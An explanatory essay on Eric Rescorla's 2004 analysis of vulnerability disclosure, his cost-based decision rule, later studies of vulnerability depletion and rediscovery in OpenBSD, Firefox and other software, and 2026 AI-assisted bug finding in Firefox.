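# Rescorla's "Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?" and the disclosure of AI flaws

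## Rescorla's question and his rule for when to disclose

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading files they should not see or taking over the machine. Companies and independent researchers put a lot of work into finding vulnerabilities. When they find one, they usually tell the software's maker, who publishes a fix with a description of the problem. Telling others about a vulnerability is called disclosure. Finders who report vulnerabilities are called white hats, and those who exploit them are called black hats. The usual argument for looking for vulnerabilities is that white hats should find them before black hats do.

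A published description also reaches black hats, and many users are slow to install fixes. Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, gave the standard example of the time. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its SQL Server database in July 2002. Six months later the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, used the same flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers in less than 15 minutes. Fisher found that security professionals disagreed about what such cases meant for disclosure. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, thought advocates of full disclosure were doing more harm than good. David Litchfield, a prominent finder of vulnerabilities, answered that black hats were searching too, and that white hats had made their search harder by already finding the easy flaws.

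Litchfield's answer depends on the supply of vulnerabilities shrinking. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla checked whether it does, using data. As far as he knew, nobody had done so before. He split the case for finding vulnerabilities into two claims: that it is better for white hats to find a vulnerability than for black hats to, and that finding vulnerabilities makes software better overall. He accepted the first claim but noted a downside, and he found only very weak evidence for the second. He concluded that he could not show from the data a gain in security large enough to justify the effort, which is a weaker claim than that disclosure does harm.

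The paper exists in several versions. Rescorla posted his *Paper announcement* (2004) on 21 January to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published vulnerabilities. Christopher Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, replied the next day that "vulnerabilities" would be a better word than "bugs", and that discoveries come in clusters whenever people learn of a new kind of flaw. In the version for that year's Workshop on Economics and Information Security, Rescorla writes "vulnerabilities", lists new classes of flaw among the possible sources of error, and thanks Cramer. The abstract he posted in June to announce the workshop paper still used the word "bugs". A six-page version followed in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The abstract of the 2005 version is milder. It keeps the finding that the data show no clear improvement in software quality, but drops the conclusion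 that there is therefore no reason to believe disclosure reduces the cost of intrusions.

### The life of a vulnerability

Rescorla describes the life of a vulnerability as a series of events. The maker ships the flaw in a release (introduction), and somebody finds it (discovery). The finder, perhaps with a few associates, may secretly use it in attacks (private exploitation). Then someone publishes a description (disclosure), black hats in general begin to use it (public exploitation), and the maker issues a patch or upgrade that fixes it (fix release). The order can vary. In Rescorla's model, disclosure and fix release happen at the same time, which he believed was common practice by then.

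Two paths through these events matter for the argument. In white hat discovery, the finder does not want to attack anyone and tells the maker, who publishes an advisory with a fix. No intrusions occur before the advisory. Afterwards they increase as knowledge of the flaw spreads, and much faster once someone circulates a ready-made attack tool. They eventually decline because people have patched or because attackers have moved on to something newer; Rescorla did not know which effect was larger. Many machines stay vulnerable for months.

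Black hat discovery begins with an extra phase, in which the finder and a small circle exploit the flaw while the maker and users don't know about it. This phase ends when a defender also finds the flaw, most likely because an alert operator noticed an attack that used it. Events then proceed as in white hat discovery. Rescorla had no good data on how long the secret phase lasts and cited one observer's estimate of about a month.

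A vulnerability costs users money through the effort of patching and through intrusions on those who do not patch in time. Rescorla assumed that patching costs about the same whether a white hat or a black hat finds the vulnerability first, so he compared only the cost of intrusions. Let C_pub be the cost of public exploitation and C_priv the cost of private exploitation. The intrusion cost is C_pub if a white hat finds the vulnerability first and C_priv + C_pub if a black hat does, so white hat discovery saves C_priv.

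### The decision rule

A white hat who finds a vulnerability that nobody else knows about must decide whether to disclose it. In a June 2004 thread on the Cryptography mailing list that carried the paper's title, Ben Laurie thought the choice was obvious, because attackers can use a flaw only if it is unfixed. Rescorla's reply (2004) gives the core of his argument, that a flaw known only to a white hat who keeps quiet causes no intrusions. Black hats have to learn of it first, either by finding it themselves or because a white hat disclosed it, so one has to ask how likely each is.

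Write p_r for the probability that someone else finds the vulnerability again, and assume that this someone is a black hat. There are two choices and two states of the world, with these costs:

| | Nobody rediscovers it (probability 1 − p_r) | A black hat rediscovers it (probability p_r) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

Disclosure costs C_pub whatever happens. Silence costs nothing in the first column and the full price of black hat discovery in the second, so its expected cost is p_r × (C_priv + C_pub). Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

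p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, after dividing both sides by the sum of the two costs,

p_r > C_pub / (C_pub + C_priv).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 25. The threshold is 100/125, or 80%, so the finder should disclose only if rediscovery is more than 80% likely. If rediscovery is 50% likely, the expected damage from staying silent is 62.5, compared with a certain 100 from disclosing. Now suppose C_priv is 900, because the few who know of the flaw use it against hospitals or banks for a year. The threshold falls to 100/1,000, or 10%. When C_pub and C_priv are equal, the threshold is 50%, so anyone who wants to disclose a flaw that is less than 50% likely to be rediscovered has to believe that the secret phase does more damage than the public one.

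The threshold also rises and falls with C_pub. Rescorla pointed out that wider use of automatic patching would lower C_pub and make disclosure look better, while attackers writing attacks faster would do the opposite. In the first invented example, patching that cut C_pub from 100 to 10 would lower the threshold from 80% to about 29%.

Rescorla inferred that p_r was low instead of measuring it. His evidence was records showing that the supply of vulnerabilities in a given release was running down slowly, if at all. The table also leaves out time, although a chance of rediscovery is meaningful only over a stated period and most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. He accounted for time separately, by discounting future intrusions.

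### What the rule assumes

Rescorla was looking for evidence that finding vulnerabilities helps, so he chose most of his simplifications to favor that conclusion and noted the exceptions. The most important simplification, used in the table, is that every rediscoverer is a black hat. In reality, a second white hat may find the flaw and disclose it, and the public would then incur C_pub later instead of now. That is no worse than disclosing today, so leaving out white hats overstates the danger of silence.

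He also assumed that somebody eventually finds every vulnerability and that patches never introduce new ones. He treated the two paths as identical apart from the secret phase. But administrators probably patch faster when they know that attacks are under way, and some of the first attackers after disclosure were already attacking before it. Both effects make the harm from black hat discovery smaller than C_priv + C_pub. He did not correct for two known biases in his data that made the supply of vulnerabilities appear to shrink faster than it did. He also left out the cost of the search itself.

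One assumption, which Rescorla flagged, could instead make his estimate of p_r too low. He assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order, with each remaining one equally likely to be next. If people tend to find the same ones first, a second finder will often follow soon after the first. His defence was that different researchers look at different parts of a program, so their finds should be mostly independent. That is plausible, but it is an argument from how researchers work, and most of the later dispute about rediscovery is about whether finds are independent.

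The rule also assumes that nobody is yet exploiting the flaw. Once attacks have begun, disclosure does immediate good as well as immediate harm, and Rescorla agreed that this changes the result of the calculation. He thought a finder who sees no sign of attacks should act as if nobody else knows about the flaw, because a low chance of rediscovery implies a low chance that someone found it earlier. This advice depends entirely on the estimate of p_r.

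He made two exceptions, the first for fixing a flaw without disclosing it. If a maker includes the fix in a regular service release without announcing it, users get the benefit without most of C_pub, and finding vulnerabilities might be worth the effort. This is generally impossible for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. Rescorla was unsure it would work even for closed software, given persistent rumours that black hats reverse-engineered patches to see what they fixed. The second exception is for research into new classes of vulnerability, and into automatic ways of finding vulnerabilities and defending against attacks, which "may very well be worthwhile". He objected to routinely publishing more instances of familiar kinds of flaw.

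### Objections about the costs

Readers of both mailing lists immediately objected to Rescorla's treatment of costs. Benjamin Franz (2004), replying to the Bugtraq announcement, said that the assumption that exploitation is lower before disclosure than at its peak afterwards was weakly justified and nearly determined the conclusion. He argued that a single fast worm built on a secret flaw could do as much damage as thousands or even millions of ordinary intrusions, so one such worm could reverse the result. He granted that one more worm built on a published flaw would count just as heavily on the other side. Birger Tödtmann (2004), a network researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, made a similar point in the June thread. He said that Rescorla had pictured a small group attacking by hand while the flaw was secret, but that a worm like Slammer might spread during that time instead,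 when nobody would have a fix or workaround.

Rescorla answered Tödtmann (2004) that his analysis did not depend on a particular ratio between the two costs. He wanted to show what someone must believe about the ratio to think that finding bugs is a good idea. He added that a worm released five days after disclosure would be nearly as bad as a zero-day worm (one that uses a vulnerability with no public fix), because so few people patch within five days. And every major worm up to then had used a known vulnerability.

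The first part of this is right about the rule but less right about the paper's conclusion. If p_r is close to zero, the ratio of C_priv to C_pub hardly matters. But Rescorla also considered the case in which the supply of vulnerabilities does shrink slowly, and there his argument required C_priv to be small compared with C_pub. He reasoned that heavy exploitation would soon be noticed, but this was a guess, since nobody had measured it.

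Nine years later, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2013) measured part of it in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus software. They identified malicious files that exploited published vulnerabilities, then looked up when those files had first appeared on any of the computers. They counted a vulnerability as privately exploited if a file had appeared before the disclosure date. They found 18 such vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011, of which 11 had not previously been linked to attacks before disclosure. Private exploitation lasted 312 days on average, far longer than the month Rescorla had cited, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

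For the typical vulnerability, this supports Rescorla, since private attacks were few and public ones vastly more numerous. The other three vulnerabilities support Franz and Tödtmann. Attacks using them infected thousands or even millions of users, and Bilge and Dumitras attribute about 370,000 undetected infections over more than two months to one of them, the flaw behind the Conficker worm. The number of attacks also doesn't translate directly into costs. Their notable cases include Stuxnet, which combined four undisclosed vulnerabilities against industrial control systems, and an attack that aimed to steal information from several companies. A few hundred infections of that kind may cost more than a very large number of infected home computers. On this evidence, C_priv is usually well below C_pub but occasionally far above it, and a finder may not be able to tell in advance which kind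 of flaw they have found.

Arnold Reinhold, also in the June thread, objected that black hats are not all alike. Organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting vulnerabilities for later use, so "We'd better keep fixing the bugs." Rescorla's reply to Reinhold (2004) was that this follows only if white hats tend to find the same bugs as black hats, and whether they do was "precisely what is at issue". This is correct about p_r, but it doesn't address the effect of patient attackers on C_priv. They raise C_priv because they save a flaw for a valuable target and take care not to give it away, and a higher C_priv lowers the amount of overlap needed for disclosure to be worthwhile.

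Other critics looked for benefits that the table leaves out. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued that the field learns from published mistakes and builds general solutions on them. Rescorla's reply to Waissbein (2004) accepted this for new classes of bug but not for "the 513th buffer overflow". A buffer overflow is a very common error in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold. The work Rescorla (2004) most wanted to see instead was mechanical protection against whole families of flaws, and he thought that moving away from the C programming language would be a good start.

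Another argument for disclosure is that publication embarrasses software makers into writing safer programs. The security writer Bruce Schneier later made the case as a buyer in *Debating Full Disclosure*, an essay for CSOOnline, saying he wanted the information he needed to push vendors to improve. Rescorla set the argument aside in a footnote because there was no good data for such an effect and some anecdotal evidence against it. That is a fair reason to leave the effect out of a calculation, but not to assume it is zero. If the effect is real, it offsets some of the harm of disclosing and lowers the threshold for doing so.

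Kurt Seifried (2004), also writing on Bugtraq, thought the question pointless because black hats, paid testers and security vendors all profit from finding flaws and will keep looking for them whatever the answer. He may well be right about finding flaws, but his argument doesn't help a white hat who already has a vulnerability decide what to do with it.

### Attacks after disclosure in 2026

AI systems now find vulnerabilities in large numbers, which has revived the worry that disclosure helps attackers. For the security firm VulnCheck's report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity (2026) collected 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. He had confirmed evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in that half-year. New entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rose 45% on the previous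 six months, while the number of vulnerabilities newly recorded as exploited rose 10%, to 495. Among those exploited, however, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

Taken at face value, the first figure means that the great majority of these disclosures have so far led to no known intrusions. C_pub would then be close to zero for most vulnerabilities and large for a few. This weakens the view that disclosure is certain to do substantial harm, but it does not determine the threshold, because a flaw that nobody attacks after publication would probably have been of little use to a black hat in secret either.

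Counts like these measure C_pub only in part, because they count vulnerabilities and C_pub is the damage from intrusions. A flaw that one attacker tried once and a flaw behind a worldwide break-in each add one to the total, which is the same problem Franz complained about. The counts also lag, since 148 of the 495 in VulnCheck's breakdown had their first evidence of exploitation more than a year after publication. Most of the AI-found vulnerabilities have been public for much less than a year, because the large AI search programmes at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI only started in April and May, as CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out. The 14 will therefore grow by an unknown amount.

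The median needs similar care, because it covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Most newly published flaws are never attacked, as far as anyone can tell, so the median does not mean that a new one will be attacked within 80 days. Adding many new entries also lowers the overall age of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue, which could lower the median even if attackers worked no faster. Garrity's other figures fit that explanation, since attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. However, Rapid7 (2026), in its *Global Threat Landscape Report*, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, so the trend depends a good deal on who is counting and what they include.

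Finally, disclosure did not cause all the harm reflected in these counts. In 23.43% of Garrity's cases, the first evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or earlier. Where the attacks came before publication, the early damage belongs to C_priv, and publication gave the victims their first chance to patch.

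## Whether finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply

Rescorla based his low estimate of p_r, the chance that someone else rediscovers a vulnerability, on records of how often people found new vulnerabilities in software as it aged. If a release has few flaws and people keep removing them, new finds should become rarer, and someone will probably find any particular remaining flaw before long. So if the rate of new finds stays steady for years, the number of flaws must be very large compared with the number already removed, and two people searching at random will seldom find the same one.

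Depletion is the fall in the number of vulnerabilities left in a release as people find and fix them. The definition covers a single release because developers keep adding code in later ones. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in August 1996 with a fixed set of flaws, and every sound patch made that set smaller, but later versions of Windows introduced new flaws. A product can therefore have as many vulnerabilities as ever even as each of its old releases has fewer.

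### The Goel-Okumoto model

Rescorla borrowed his main model from software reliability engineering, where testers use it to predict how many bugs a program still has. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that the expected rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws nobody has found yet:

rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the total number of vulnerabilities in the release, t is the time since it came out, and b is the fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities that people find per unit of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has 100 vulnerabilities and people find 2% of the remainder each month. They find about two in the first month. After 35 months they have found half of the vulnerabilities and are finding about one a month, and after 70 months they are finding about one every two months.

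The model also gives the chance that someone will find a particular remaining flaw. If θ = 1/b is the average time until someone finds a vulnerability, the chance of discovery within a period Δt is 1 − e^(−Δt/θ), however old the flaw is. In the invented example, θ is 50 months, so the chance is about 21% over one year and 91% over ten. Rescorla used this chance as an upper limit on p_r. That use depends on his assumption that people find flaws in random order, and he did not count actual rediscoveries.

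### Rescorla's regressions

Rescorla took his data from the 19 May 2003 edition of ICAT, an index of published vulnerabilities run by the US standards institute NIST. He selected the programs with at least 20 vulnerabilities, dropped the programs whose release dates he could not find, and dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest version it affected. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities.

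Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery in two ways. He counted the vulnerabilities found per quarter in each of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they had entered any of the programs, and counted how many were found per quarter as each year's group aged. The slope in this table is the change in the number found per quarter from one quarter to the next. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the true rate were constant.

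| Release or cohort | Slope | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | +0.06 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | −0.63 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Introduced 1997 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Introduced 1998 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Introduced 1999 | −1.25 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |
| Introduced 2000 | −1.04 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

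Only the 1999 cohort shows a clear decline. Rescorla correctly concluded that he could not reject the hypothesis of a constant rate, but he had so little data that the test could have missed a real trend. Red Hat 7.0 had 51 vulnerabilities in less than three years, or four to five a quarter. Its fitted line falls from about eight finds a quarter to fewer than two, which would be rapid depletion if it were real. Given the standard error, the true slope could be anywhere from about −1.6 to +0.3, so the data are compatible with a release that is nearly exhausted and with one where finds are slowly increasing.

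Seven of the eight slopes are negative, but this is weak evidence of a decline because the groups overlap, since one flaw can affect several programs, and some errors in the data create a false decline. For example, people who report a vulnerability often check only recent versions, so the index can list an old flaw as a recent one. When Rescorla looked up about 100 missing version numbers by hand and added those vulnerabilities, the p-value for the 2000 cohort fell from 0.057 to 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05. He took this instability as a sign of an artefact, but a real, modest decline would also behave this way in a small sample.

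Rescorla also had no independent measure of how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. A steady rate of discovery could come from steady effort on a huge stock or from increasing effort on a shrinking one. His only indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain.

### The pooled fit and the cost of waiting

When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, he did find a downward trend, with θ at 48.6 months. He thought this exaggerated depletion because his records covered only a few years. A program released near the end of that period could not yet have any old vulnerabilities, so old ones were bound to be scarce in the data. When he restricted the analysis to severe vulnerabilities, the decline was slightly slower, with θ at 53.6 months.

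He estimated from the pooled data that the half-life of a vulnerability, the time it takes people to find half the stock, was about 2.5 years. (The exponential curve itself gives 2.8 years, and a later passage gives 3.5.) With θ at 48.6 months, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year is about 22%. He thought this was the fastest depletion the data could support, and he could not rule out that there was none. With no depletion, p_r would be close to zero, and disclosure would do harm whatever the costs. He accepted that zero was unrealistic, because people sometimes rediscover vulnerabilities. He suggested that a few obvious flaws get found repeatedly while a large remainder hardly shrinks.

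Slow depletion raises a problem for his case against disclosure. If somebody eventually finds every flaw, then p_r is 1, and the decision rule says that a white hat should always disclose. Rescorla's answer was to discount the damage because it comes later. At a yearly discount rate d, a cost of 1 next year counts as 1 − d today. Let C_BHD be the full cost of black hat discovery, C_priv + C_pub. If a black hat finds the flaw t months from now, the cost as seen from today is C_BHD × (1 − d)^(t/12). Weighting each future month by the chance that discovery happens then, (1/θ)e^(−t/θ), and adding up all the months gives

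expected cost of silence = C_BHD / (1 − θ × ln(1 − d)/12).

The logarithm is negative, so the denominator is greater than 1 and the expected cost of silence is less than C_BHD. At a discount rate of 3%, the denominator is 1.12 and the expected cost is 0.89 C_BHD; at 12%, the expected cost is 0.66 C_BHD. (The discount factor printed in the paper has a stray minus sign, but the paper's results match this formula.) Disclosing today costs C_pub, so it is cheaper only if black hat discovery costs at least 12% more than white hat discovery at the lower discount rate, or 52% more at the higher one.

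Black hat discovery adds the damage from private exploitation (C_priv). Disclosure is worthwhile if C_priv divided by the damage from public exploitation (C_pub) exceeds roughly the average wait in years times the discount rate. For a four-year wait and a 3% annual rate, C_priv must be more than 12% of C_pub. Rescorla doubted that it reached even 10%, and the attack counts from Bilge and Dumitras support him for most flaws but not all.

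The calculation also assumes that an attack in four years would hit as many machines as one today. Rescorla noted that some programs lose users and others gain them. For a program that is losing users, waiting is better than the formula suggests, because hardly anyone may be running it when a black hat finds the flaw.

### OpenBSD

Rescorla had asked for better data, and in 2005 Ozment tried to supply it in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He listed the faults of ICAT. Its discovery dates could be wrong by months, and could be later still if a maker had worked on a fix in secret. It included only vulnerabilities with an identifier from the CVE catalogue, which began in September 1999, and many earlier flaws never got one. The introduction dates were also unreliable, though Ozment agreed that this error biased the results toward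 showing depletion.

He studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had made security their main selling point and kept a public record of every change to the code. For each vulnerability, he used that record to find when the faulty code was written and when it was repaired. He identified 39 vulnerabilities that were present in version 2.2, released in December 1997, and were found in the next 30 months. He then tried ten reliability models on the monthly counts. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the supply was being depleted. One estimated that about 11 vulnerabilities were left in the release and the other about 4, with an upper limit of 18.

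This was weak support, because a couple of acceptable fits are not surprising with ten models and 39 data points. Ozment wrote that models without depletion might fit the same data, a point he credited to Rescorla. He claimed only that depletion could not yet be ruled out.

A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter replaced the analysis with a larger one, *Milk or Wine*, which followed fifteen versions of OpenBSD from May 1998 to November 2005 and collected 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already in the code when version 2.3, the first in the study, came out. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two halves do not overlap. A separate trend test became significant by the end of the sixth year. Only one of seven models passed Ozment and Schechter's checks. In that model,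 the expected rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities.

The decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the foundational vulnerabilities to come to light, which is close to Rescorla's half-life. The new data also show that the 2005 models had put the number remaining far too low. Ozment's first data set ended at about the time version 2.7 came out in mid-2000, and his models estimated that 4 or 11 vulnerabilities were left. People found 60 more foundational vulnerabilities after that release. The two data sets start from different versions and draw on different databases, so the comparison is rough, but 60 is far above even the upper limit of 18. In an opening note added to the 2005 paper, Ozment says that depletion starts later and is slower than he had estimated. The 67.6% comes from the same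 family of methods and deserves similar caution, but the fall from 58 reports to 28 does not depend on any model.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either. If fewer people were examining old OpenBSD code by 2003, reports would have fallen even if the flaws were no harder to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a link of this kind in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, where the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter also deliberately chose a system likely to show a decline. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed none, less carefully developed systems would not either, so finding a decline there doesn't establish one in Windows.

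Their study also shows that using up the vulnerabilities in one release does not necessarily make the product safer, because later versions can add new ones, as they did with the other 53. Still, 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so removing old flaws did improve the whole system. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

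By 2020, the evidence suggested that finding vulnerabilities slowly depleted the supply, at least in well-maintained open-source software. All of that evidence came from a period when people found vulnerabilities using tools that improved gradually.

### What AI found in old code

In 2026 AI systems found many flaws that people had missed. Some of those in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, were about 25 years old. They had gone unnoticed even though OpenSSL's developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, after a notorious flaw in 2014. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD itself, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. That bug dates from around the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. It is consistent with their estimate that about a third of the foundational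 vulnerabilities were still there in 2005, but it had survived two more decades of searching.

Rescorla had used the same kind of evidence in 2004, pointing to flaws in the remote-login program OpenSSH that its developers' audits had missed. Old bugs show that the supply was never exhausted, but they are little evidence of its size, because someone who finds every bug will also find old ones along the way.

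The best numbers are for Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. Early in 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the code for two weeks. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified.

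Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, as many as it would have fixed in 14 to 21 months at its old pace. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, and its examples include bugs 15 and 20 years old. The pool of flaws useful to a black hat is smaller than these counts suggest. The ratings describe what a flaw might allow, and Mozilla does not usually check whether an attacker could use it. Most attacks on Firefox need several flaws in combination, because the browser isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to build working attacks from the bugs it had found, it built two in several hundred attempts, in a test setup without that isolation.

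A steady 20 to 30 fixes a month is the kind of record that led Rescorla to infer that the supply of vulnerabilities was too large to deplete. Fixes jumped in April because the search changed, so the earlier steady rate must have partly reflected how much the searchers could do. This supports both the objection that his data did not account for effort and his belief that many vulnerabilities were left to find.

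### Emptying the pool or reaching a deeper layer

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that the supply of vulnerabilities can now be used up, declaring that "The defects are finite". It reasons that programmers built Firefox in modules so that people could reason about it, which limits how intricate its bugs can be. Elite human researchers could have found every bug that Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla knew of no kind of bug that such researchers could find and the model could not. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that the defenders' automated tools had missed, but they would lose it if defenders could find all such flaws cheaply.

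The counts also fit a less hopeful reading, in which each finder uses up only the flaws it can detect, and a stronger one finds more. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview found twelve times as many just after those 22 had been fixed. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model then found 81 more that nobody had disclosed. In May Mozilla wrote, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox".

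The sequence from 22 to 271 to 81 does not cleanly test either reading. Anthropic's two-week search began with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and covered nearly 6,000 files. For the later search, Mozilla had built its own system, which ran many copies of the model on different files at once and required a working test case for each bug. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found many previously unknown bugs, so part of the increase from 22 to 271 came from better tools and wider coverage. The 81 later finds could be subtle flaws that Mythos Preview had missed, ordinary ones in files it had not searched, or new ones in code written since April.

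Later totals do not settle whether finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counted 167 security fixes in the October release and credited all of them to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's own figure is half that, so some probably came from elsewhere. The published totals also no longer mean the same thing. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now issues a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally, where it used to group many under one. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

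A better test would run one model repeatedly over all of a fixed release until it found almost nothing new, then run a stronger model over the same release. If the stronger model also found almost nothing, that would support Mozilla's view, while a few hundred new flaws would mean that the first model had exhausted only the layer it could find. Dating each flaw, as Ozment did for OpenBSD, would separate old flaws from those in new code. Until someone does this, the layered reading fits the evidence somewhat better, since large searches have kept finding more flaws and Mozilla itself had not run out of flaws to find. But three searches in less than a year are limited evidence, and a finite pool would also yield hundreds of flaws before it was exhausted.

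New code could replenish the supply of vulnerabilities in either case. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that heavy use of AI in programming might make software too complex for people to understand, with bugs growing more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Fixing the flaws that models find also takes a lot of work. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), the Firefox team now devotes 27% of its engineering effort to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Rescorla's comparison of white hat and black hat discovery left out the work of fixing flaws, but that work matters when the alternative is never looking for them.

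Disclosure can be worthwhile, however, even if defenders never empty the pool, because a flaw that no black hat can find does no harm. The decision depends on how quickly the flaws that black hats can find run out. If AI cut the average time before one of those is found from four years to one, C_priv would have to be only about 3% of C_pub for disclosure to be worthwhile at a 3% discount rate, compared with 12% in Rescorla's calculation. A flaw that only the most capable unreleased models can find may still go undiscovered for years.

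## How often two people find the same vulnerability

Rescorla inferred a low probability of rediscovery (p_r) from the number of vulnerabilities and the assumption that people find them in random order. He did not count any actual rediscoveries. Even so, his pooled data were consistent with a rate of about 22% a year.

Several groups have since measured the rediscovery rate directly, as the share of vulnerabilities that someone finds again within a stated period. Their results range from under 1% to about 40%, largely because the periods vary from 90 days to 14 years.

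### Easy and hard flaws

A large supply of vulnerabilities does not guarantee that rediscovery is rare if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a hypothetical release has 1,000 vulnerabilities, 50 of them easy to find and 950 hard. In a year, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. Each searcher therefore finds 34.5 flaws on average, 25 of them easy. If flaws were found in random order, the second searcher would have a 3.45% chance of finding any given flaw the first had found. But because the second searcher finds half of the first searcher's 25 easy flaws, about 37% of the first searcher's finds are duplicated. Together, the two have removed less than 6% of the supply.

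More generally, let p be the first searcher's chance of finding a flaw and q the second's, both of which vary from flaw to flaw. Then the chance that the second searcher finds something the first has found is

mean(q) + cov(p, q) / mean(p).

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive if the two people tend to find the same flaws easy. It is zero if they find flaws in random order, and the number of flaws determines the rediscovery rate only in that case. Rescorla's defence, that researchers look at different parts of a program, amounts to claiming that the covariance is small.

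An early reason to doubt this was Cramer's point in 2004 that discoveries come in clusters. Ozment later gave several more reasons. Searchers use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. Searchers also turn to new targets at the same time. Between August and October 2004, for example, they published 22 vulnerabilities in the graphics libraries of various operating systems. Many users are also likely to run into the most obvious flaws in a new product. Ozment accepted that these influences also limit the usefulness of reliability models, including his own.

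### Counting duplicate reports

Most rediscoveries leave no record, because people gain little by reporting a flaw that already has a fix. Ozment therefore looked at the period between the first report and the fix, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credited several people with the same vulnerability. From 2002 to 2004, the bulletins credited somebody for 182 vulnerabilities. Ozment read the finders' announcements and wrote to the finders to exclude collaborations. He confirmed independent finds for 14 of the 182, or 7.7%. In one case the two reports were nine days apart, and in another they were more than two years apart.

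Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, so the 7.7% covers a few months rather than a year. If the period was three months and rediscovery continued at the same pace, the full-year figure would be 27%. Ozment concluded that rediscovery was too common to neglect. His count rules out a p_r near zero but is compatible with the 22% from Rescorla's own fit.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, applied the same idea to 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source products. At least two independent parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. This is the corrected figure from October 2017. In the July version, they had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and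 others were repeat reports from the same person. A manual check lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues still counted a flaw if both Google's system and an outsider had found it, since attackers can run such tools too.

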